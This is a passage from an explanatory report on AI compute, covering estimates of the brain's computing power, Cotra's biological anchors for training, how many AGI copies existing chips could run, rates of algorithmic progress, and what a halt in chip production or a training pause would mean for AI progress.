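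So the card only just reaches the limit, and nearly all of the safety margin comes from the unjustified factor of 100. Other forecasters expected AGI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate among 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI of human ability would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 times the speed of the card, even though the estimate was for a lower standard of ability than Byrnes's. At the other extreme, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995. Byrnes could find no written argument for that.

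Commenters on the post objected that a GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so dense tables of the brain's wiring would be mostly zeros. One commenter calculated that processing their 10^15 entries a hundred times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's limit. A program could skip the zeros, but then memory speed would be the bottleneck. If each of the 10^14 operations per second needs one byte from memory, the chip must read 10^14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can read 10^12, so by this estimate a single human-sized system would need a hundred cards.

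Byrnes replied that software doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. Language models already use compact, dense networks to do much of what the brain's language areas do. He estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, does a tenth of the arithmetic that those areas do in a comparable stretch of thinking. He put a forward and backward pass at 3×10^11 FLOP, but the usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10^12, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to roughly threefold. One critic agreed that GPT-3 and the language areas compute much the same thing, but said the brain uses far less energy and learns from far less data. Byrnes seems right that useful software can ignore most of the brain's anatomy, since language models do. But this doesn't establish his 10^14 figure, because nobody has shown a system on one gaming card that comes near the standard he set.

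### Memory as a separate limit

A system must also store what it knows. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He guessed that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes and that it would still contain a hundred times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would therefore take up about one gigabyte. If it occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

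In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had not clearly distinguished the information a brain uses from the capacity it needs while learning, when it may have to track countless weak hypotheses. He kept his headline odds, saying he had allowed for errors of this size.

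The correction still matters for particular machines. A 100-gigabyte system would not fit in the memory of an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, or an H100 with 80. Byrnes thinks most of a person's memories are inactive at any moment, so a computer could keep inactive ones in slower storage. That seems plausible, though it depends on an algorithm nobody has written.

Counting synapses instead gives a far larger memory estimate. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, a brain would need 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s, even though a single H100 could supply Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. This thousandfold gap between 100 gigabytes and 100 terabytes is as wide as many of the disagreements about how many FLOP/s are needed, but it gets less attention.

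The bandwidth needed also depends on whether copies of an AGI can share one set of parameters, as conversations with a language model do. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning while it works. If each copy changed its own parameters, the chip would have to read a separate set for each one, and it could run far fewer copies than its arithmetic speed suggests.

### Training: one childhood or all of evolution?

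Training is harder to estimate because it isn't clear what counts as training a human brain. Byrnes points out that bringing up a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, that is 6×10^22 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Yet Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. Byrnes has no good explanation for why the two ratios differ by seven orders of magnitude. If the smaller ratio applied to AGI, a few dozen gaming PCs could in principle train one within a year, though Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, thought memory needs alone would require about a thousand GPUs.

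Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built a forecast around this ambiguity in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike AGI, TAI is defined by its impact rather than its skill, but a model that could do most intellectual work would very probably qualify as both. Cotra used six "anchors" to estimate how much compute it would take to train TAI in a single run with 2020 methods. Epoch AI summarised them in 2022.

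The *lifetime anchor* assumes that AI could learn as efficiently as a person. It counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32, about a billion seconds, so Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would give 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's numbers are higher. In Epoch AI's summary, they start from about 10^27 FLOP, which presumably already allows for less efficient learning, and have a median of 10^28. Cotra thought even the starting figure was too low, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than nature at comparable jobs.

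The *evolution anchor* counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, on the theory that evolution was a search that eventually found the human brain. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm, and arrived at 10^41 FLOP, or roughly 6,000 FLOP/s per creature over 500 million years. This figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived and died, although people sometimes treat it as an upper bound. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the figure as 10^45 instead of 10^41.

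Three *neural network anchors* carry most of the weight. They assume a model that does as much arithmetic as the brain for each second of experience and has as many parameters as neural networks of that size usually have. Larger models need more training examples, and researchers have measured roughly how many more. What nobody knows is how long each example must be. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the answer comes almost at once. A decision about how to run a research project might take months to prove right or wrong. The calculation is

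training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × horizon length,

where a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Longer horizons therefore multiply the cost directly. Even the short-horizon median of 10^32 FLOP would amount to about three billion years of experience for a model running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

The *genome anchor* keeps the brain's processing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each training example would need to last years, because training would resemble evolution, in which it takes a lifetime to test a genome.

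The last column of the table shows how long all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would take to perform each amount of computation, at the rate of 6×10^28 FLOP per 100 days calculated earlier.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Time on the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 17 days |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% | 460 years |
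| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 4,600 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3×10^34 | 30% | 140,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% | 46 million years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 460 billion years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six estimates being much too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so miscounting the world's chips by a factor of two would be trivial by comparison.

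These times assume that methods have not improved since 2020. If they have become about three times as efficient each year, as the retrospective estimates, five years of progress would cut every entry by a factor of about 240. The short-horizon run would then take about two years on the whole stock, and the medium-horizon run nearly 600 years. On these numbers the short-horizon anchor is close to feasible and the medium-horizon one still isn't, though gains measured on language models may not carry over to AGI.

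Cotra's weighted average implied a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. According to the retrospective, she expected effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030. This correction concerns how quickly developers approach the compute requirement and isn't new evidence about its size.

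### Extrapolating from current models

The alternative is to ask how much larger today's models would have to become. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that scaling alone would produce AGI, which it calls optimistic. It considers models with 10 to 100 trillion parameters, but stresses that the scale AGI needs is very uncertain.

The training formula turns these sizes into compute. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A 10-trillion-parameter model would then need 200 trillion tokens, and

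6 × 10^13 × 2×10^14 ≈ 1.2×10^28 FLOP.

A model ten times larger would also need ten times as many tokens, so its training would take 1.2×10^30 FLOP. The whole stock of chips at the end of 2025 could do the smaller run in 20 days and the larger one in about five and a half years. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less computing power. Finding that many useful tokens may be harder than finding the chips.

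Even the larger run is more than 10,000 times smaller than Cotra's medium-horizon median. The two approaches differ mainly on whether a model can learn to do long tasks from short examples. Extrapolating from language models assumes that, with some further training, the skills a model learns by predicting the next word will carry over to projects that last weeks. Cotra's medium and long anchors assume that the model must train on long examples.

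### What recent models show

Existing models provide a partial test of these estimates. Grok 4's training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times what a brain would use during one human upbringing at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but it did not produce AGI. Adjusted as before for better methods, the run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Either the brain does much more arithmetic than Carlsmith's central estimate, or current methods learn much less from each operation than a child does. The second explanation looks more likely, because a child reads far less text than a language model does.

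The horizon anchors are harder to test. The retrospective rules out the shortest one, arguing that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. It relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long tasks can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls to 50%. But METR measures the length of tasks that a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples the model must learn from. A model trained on short examples might be good at long tasks, in which case the shortest anchor would still be possible.

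In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. If models had to practise on day-long examples, and those examples took as much compute as Cotra assumed, this ability should have required far more compute than any company owned. The result is evidence for the lower training estimates, but it is limited because METR's tasks come largely from software and have clear measures of success. AGI would also have to handle work whose results are slow to appear or difficult to judge.

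The strongest models of 2026 would be the best test, but their developers don't disclose how much compute went into them. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models released this year, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of the recent improvement came from larger training runs.

### How many copies could the installed chips run?

Dividing the computing power of the installed stock by the requirement of one AGI gives the number of copies it could run. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 have a combined 16-bit speed of about 2×10^22 FLOP/s, or 7×10^21 at 35% utilisation. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, they could run seven million copies at human speed. The result changes in direct proportion to the assumed requirement:

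| FLOP/s per copy | Where the figure comes from | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range from counting spikes | 700 million |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper limit | 70 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 7 million |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range from counting spikes | 70,000 |
| 10^21 | Level Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance of exceeding | 7 |

Limited memory could lower these numbers. The stock has roughly 80 gigabytes for each H100e, or 1.6 billion gigabytes in total. If each copy needed 100 gigabytes of its own, the stock could hold 16 million copies, so arithmetic would remain the tighter limit in the central case. It could hold only 16,000 if each copy needed 100 terabytes.

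The other way to count starts from the number of tokens a real model produces. The leading developers don't publish the size of their current models, so the best example is GPT-4, from 2023. Building on figures from SemiAnalysis, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that one H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second, allowing for memory bandwidth. The whole stock would produce about five billion tokens a second. Davidson takes ten tokens a second as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. At that rate, the stock could run about 500 million copies.

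They would be copies of GPT-4, though, which is not an AGI. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 uses roughly 176 billion parameters for each token. A model that used 10 trillion would do about 57 times as much arithmetic, and the stock could run about nine million copies. This is close to the seven million from the brain-based calculation, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. If the model also needed a thousand tokens of trial and error for every token's worth of human thought, the stock could run only about 9,000 copies.

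Published estimates disagree for similar reasons. Davidson calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the hardware that trained it. He divided the training compute by the length of the run to get a speed of 3×10^18 FLOP/s, then divided that by 10^12 FLOP per token and ten tokens a second per copy. He expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each of the next two generations, because the training cluster would grow faster than the compute needed per token. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers might run the equivalent of 100 million people soon after reaching AGI. He assumed that better methods would keep the compute needed per token flat, and he equated one person's thinking with only about 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted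 in the same year that the chips used for training could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

All three forecasters counted only the training hardware one developer would have, not the whole world's stock. An AGI developer might soon add rented chips to its own, since it could afford to outbid most other customers for them. The forecasters also assumed that a token from the AI is worth about as much as a token of human thought. That may be too generous if the earliest AGI needs many attempts at each task. In that case, AGI would be scarce at first, and its developer would have a strong reason to make it cheaper to run.

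### Enough arithmetic for an unknown algorithm

Carlsmith's and Byrnes's estimates apply only to running an AGI, because both assume the software already exists. If it did, the chips already installed would very probably be enough. They could run tens of thousands of copies even if each needed 10^17 FLOP/s, and would fall short only if the brain's computing or memory requirements were close to the most extreme estimates.

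Whether existing hardware could train AGI depends on which of Cotra's anchors or the extrapolations from language models is right. Existing hardware would be enough for the lifetime anchor or the 10-trillion-parameter model, and might be enough for the short-horizon anchor if recent gains in efficiency carry over. It would not be enough for the remaining anchors. Cotra gave those 70% of the weight, although the performance of recent models is a reason to give them less.

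No one has made a comparable estimate of the compute needed to discover the method. The evolution anchor comes closest because it includes a search as well as the training of one brain, but engineers search far less blindly than evolution did. The other anchors cover only a single successful run, and developers have so far used several times as much compute on experiments as on final runs.

A chip that can do as much arithmetic as the brain still needs the right software to match the brain's abilities. An H100 has the same rated speed whether it runs a chess program, a weather model or a language model. Training can produce software that no programmer could have written by hand. But someone has to choose the network, the data and the measure of success, and Carlsmith points out that it is an open question which kinds of training lead to which abilities. By his central estimate of the brain's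 computing power, Grok 4's training used as much arithmetic as hundreds of human childhoods, but it did not produce all the abilities that a child develops in one.

Even so, more hardware can make it easier to find an algorithm for AGI. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI had existed for decades but became competitive only when much more compute was available. An idea already in print might provide most of what AGI needs, but researchers may not recognise this until they try it at a large enough scale.

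## Could AI progress continue if no new chips were made?

If every AI chip factory closed tomorrow but data centres and researchers kept working, AI would very probably go on improving for some time. Developers could devote more of the existing chips to their largest training runs and find methods that need less computing power. How long this would last depends mostly on whether research itself needs a growing supply of chips, and researchers disagree about that.

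A complete halt in chip production is an extreme assumption, but it isolates the contribution of new hardware. Epoch AI expects the stock of computing power to keep growing for years if companies only stop increasing their spending on chips, because each year's purchases would add to it and newer chips would do more for the same money.

### Using more of the existing stock

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although data on closed models is scarce after early 2025. A 100-day run on every chip sold by the end of 2025 would use about 120 times as much compute as Grok 4's training run. At fivefold growth, training runs would reach that size in three years, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

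Three years is too generous, because no developer controls every chip. The same arithmetic gives less time for more realistic pools:

| Chips available at the end of 2025 | Size of a 100-day run, relative to Grok 4's | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stock | 120 | 3.0 |
| Five leading American developers together | 37 | 2.2 |
| Google | 24 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 1.5 |

Even these figures assume that the owner stops serving customers and running experiments for 100 days. If OpenAI used half its chips to serve customers, its 18 months would shrink to about a year.

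Grok 4 also dates from July 2025, so developers may already have used some of this room. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about seven times the size of Grok 4's by October 2026, while the stock of chips has roughly doubled since the end of 2025. The gap would then be about 35-fold, or a little over two years of growth. It could be wider, because training runs seem to have grown more slowly than this recently.

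After a halt, a developer could get more chips only by taking them from someone else. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, even though new chips kept arriving. Without new chips, the price would presumably rise much further, and users who earn little from each chip would drop out first. Developers could also raise utilisation or train for longer, since a 300-day run does three times as much arithmetic as a 100-day one. But they couldn't repeat these gains every year, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and few companies would want to wait years for a model.

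### How fast algorithms improve

If chip production stopped, effective compute would keep growing for as long as methods improved, even after developers had run out of spare chips. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If that amount falls to a third, the same chips can do training that used to take three times as many.

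For several years the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Later estimates are mostly higher, but they differ enormously from one another.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve a measurement problem. Models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, so no single test can track progress for long. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and estimated the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model on a common scale. They then assumed that

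capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer content with last year's capability could therefore lower ln(training compute) by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.8, which means using about six times less compute.

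The estimate's weak point is *k*, which is in the denominator and is based on only four models in each generation. The estimated annual gain is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to anywhere from no gain to 50-fold.

Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models actually improved by 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the central estimates, an improvement of that size would take nearly two years without larger training runs, instead of one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. But the software half came from companies whose research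 staff and experimental compute were both growing fast, and the compute would stop growing after a chip halt.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly developers learn to match an *existing* capability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level on an index of test scores, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached that level at each date from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

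The results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the full post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the benchmark-stitching paper, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. MIRI repeated the analysis without them and got 44-fold instead of 60-fold, while the median stayed the same, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests and newer models do more reasoning when they answer. A model that reasons for longer can match an older one with less training, but each answer takes more computation. Shah forecast that within a year a rival would match the score of one recent DeepSeek model using about 13 times less training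 compute, so he and MIRI roughly agreed about the next year.

Matching the best AI systems is easier than surpassing them, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Distillation by itself doesn't produce a model better than the one it copies. If chip production stopped, many more groups would soon be able to build systems as good as today's best, but this would not show that the best systems could keep improving.

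In the same essay, from February 2026, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but warns that the number might change from day to day. There is hardly any public data on the compute used for post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Statistical models often rely on the false assumption that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Comparing particular AI models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A year of progress at that pace would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million.

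| Estimate | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, leading models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, overall guess | 20× | 2–200× |

The intervals in the table don't all have the same meaning, but the table is better evidence for a severalfold gain per year than for any exact figure. Even a threefold gain per year would contribute more to progress than the growth in the stock of chips, if the gain could continue without that growth.

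### Improvements that need large training runs

That condition may not hold. The usual estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. To test this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with improvements removed one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed.

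Experiments on small models showed much less progress than the standard estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Together, the improvements tested made the models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token still leaves the total below 100-fold.

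This is probably because the most important improvement saves more compute at larger scale. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced an older type called the LSTM after 2017. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3×10^16. They extended the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and calculated a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. Choosing a better balance between parameters and training data (Chinchilla scaling) contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

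If so, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be larger training runs getting more out of two old ones. Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure of progress can then mislead, because the result depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers of a single design seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress against an earlier transformer design, over which its advantage stays at twofold. After a chip halt, developers would keep the advantage that transformers have over LSTMs at today's scale, but that advantage would stop growing once training runs stopped growing.

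Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme case to show what this could mean. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms and *T* the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds no capability because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms.

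It is uncertain whether real algorithms behave anything like this. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTM runs were smaller, so they extrapolated the trend across several orders of magnitude. They didn't test improvements in data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible, but it fitted curves to published models, which can't isolate the effect of one change as an experiment can. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats dependence on scale as a matter of degree. Some improvements become steadily more useful with scale, while others barely help, or even do harm, until models are large.

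Better data may also explain much of the measured progress, and companies can improve data without larger training runs. They now filter web text heavily, generate artificial examples, and spend billions of dollars on data and practice tasks for their models. Epoch AI argues that data explains recent progress better than scale does, since models improved during the year before its essay while training compute grew little. Progress from better data could continue after a chip halt, though generating artificial data also uses chips.

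Past progress may also understate what researchers could do with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found methods suited to ever-larger runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If no new chips were made, companies would have a strong incentive to look for methods that improve runs of a fixed size, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. If they were easy to find, companies would probably have found more of them already, because saving compute already saves money.

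### Does research need more chips?

Discovering methods takes chips too, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and some work only in large ones. Training GPT-2 to reason before answering, for example, would probably have been a waste of effort. A company with many good ideas but few chips would therefore have trouble telling which ideas were worth pursuing.

Economists describe this problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2% more researchers per unit of compute, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, more of one input is of limited use without more of the other.

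A standard formula shows how much this matters:

research output = (½ × researchers^*r* + ½ × compute^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity.

Start with one unit of each input. Forethought imagines a future AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the number of researchers by 900. Leave the compute for experiments unchanged:

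- With an elasticity of 2, *r* is ½ and output is (½ × 30 + ½)² ≈ 240. Research goes 240 times as fast.
- With an elasticity of ½, *r* is −1 and output is 1 / (½ × 1/900 + ½) ≈ 2. Research goes twice as fast, and even infinitely many researchers could not push it beyond that.

So the same large group of AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of new chips, or it could spend nearly all its time waiting for experiments to finish.

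*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using the wages, staff and research compute of four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Its main specification found that the two are strong substitutes. The conclusion changes if progress depends on experiments that must grow in proportion to the largest models. If a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as a leading training run, and leading runs grow fivefold, a company needs five times as much compute to do the same number of experiments.

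A chip halt would harm AI progress somewhat less than it first appears. If the largest training runs stopped growing, the experiments needed to improve them would stop needing more compute, so the existing chips could run the same number each year. But researchers would probably need more experiments for each new discovery as they used up the easier ideas.

The data cover four companies, with rough figures for wages and research compute, so they cannot show which specification is right. In a later paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and see which teams make more progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or twice the compute.

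### AI systems as researchers

Automated AI researchers run on chips, so they can't simply substitute for them. One copy working at human speed needs about three H100s, assuming it uses as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and the chips run at 35% utilisation. A company that replaced each of 1,000 people with the equivalent of 900 such copies would need the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s, more than OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. It would have to take chips from experiments and customers, or make the AI run on much less computing power.

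Better software could help AI progress continue without new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips and separates two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency gets more research from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so running more copies of the same AI helps less and less while people must still do an essential part of the work. It omits the compute needed for training and experiments, so it probably understates how hard a chip halt would be to overcome.

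Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in staff or chips. Better AI would speed up research, and faster research would produce better AI. For progress to keep accelerating, each round of improvement has to give the next round a big enough push:

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1,

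with each change measured in proportional terms. They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' method of combining tests, and set the third term at 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, every extra ECI point must raise effective research effort by at least 15%.

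Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. On these numbers, AI progress with fixed inputs would continue but gradually slow down.

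This result is fragile because it uses an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the first term rises from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. If much of the measured gain instead came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the first term should be lower and the threshold higher. After considering both corrections, Epoch AI found runaway progress less likely than before, but still gave about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold within a single year.

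The middle term is also changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the models increasingly useful. But METR found limits when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, could keep making progress for longer. This was a single agent run, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that a company can't yet get an unlimited supply of useful ideas just by using more chips to run more agents.

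### How long the chips would last

Without replacements, the stock of chips would slowly shrink as they broke. In 2024, Meta published an unusually detailed record of the failures that occurred while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory interrupted training about 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of these chips in a year. The true rate was probably lower, since operators can repair or restart many faulty chips. However, chips may fail more often as they age.

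If 9% of chips failed each year, three-quarters would still work after three years and half after about seven. A much more pessimistic rate of 25% would leave 42% after three years. Even then, if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Owners normally retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If there were no newer ones to buy, they would keep the old ones running as long as they could.

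Wear on existing chips would not quickly end the ability to train large models. It would matter more if algorithms stopped improving, or if the halt in production lasted a decade or more.

### Compute overhang

A chip halt would push developers to use their existing hardware more fully, but a pause in AI training could leave hardware underused. If governments banned large training runs while factories kept making chips, the hardware available for a large run would grow throughout the ban. The prospect of this buildup, called a compute overhang, is a common argument against pausing AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner could make the transition slower and safer because there would be less of an overhang.

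Suppose a ban lasts two years, and each year the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold. Over the two years, hardware would grow about sixfold and efficiency ninefold, so the first developers to start again could use about 56 times as much effective compute as before. They might make as much progress in one training run as they would otherwise have made in several, with less chance to find problems in intermediate models. If chip production also stopped, only the ninefold gain from algorithms would remain.

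The calculation assumes that everything except training continues as usual. Companies buy chips largely because they expect better models to bring in more revenue, so a long ban would probably reduce their orders. Demand for existing models would sustain some orders, but those chips would still be in use serving customers when the ban ended. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. Gundlach and colleagues note that limits on compute make improvements harder to discover as well as to use, because a method that greatly improves large models may show little benefit in small ones. A ban on large training runs would therefore prevent some of the research that the overhang argument depends on.

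A developer also could not jump straight to a training run many times larger than any before it. The right training settings change with scale, and engineers learn them partly from runs of intermediate size. They might work through those sizes faster than they would without a ban, but they would need some time at each.

A pause could still delay dangerous capabilities, even if progress afterwards was unusually fast. After a two-year ban on training, developers would have no more chips and no better algorithms than if they had kept training, and probably fewer chips and worse algorithms. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to expect less gradual progress after a pause, but not to expect AGI earlier than without one. Whether the delay is worth the faster progress afterwards depends on what people do with the extra time and whether they also limit the supply of chips.

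Limiting chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving, and this is a problem for any treaty that caps training compute. At MIRI's catch-up rate, the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls 20-fold a year. A capability that first took 5×10^26 FLOP would take 2.5×10^25 after one year and 1.25×10^24 after two. Ten thousand H100s could complete that smallest run in four or five days.

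## What limits how many AI chips can be made?

Factories can't make as many AI chips as companies want to buy. Each chip goes through several industries before it can be used, and in most of them only one to three firms can do the job. The scarcest input limits the number of finished chips. That input was packaging in late 2024, is probably memory in late 2026, and may be electricity by 2030.

### From wafer to die

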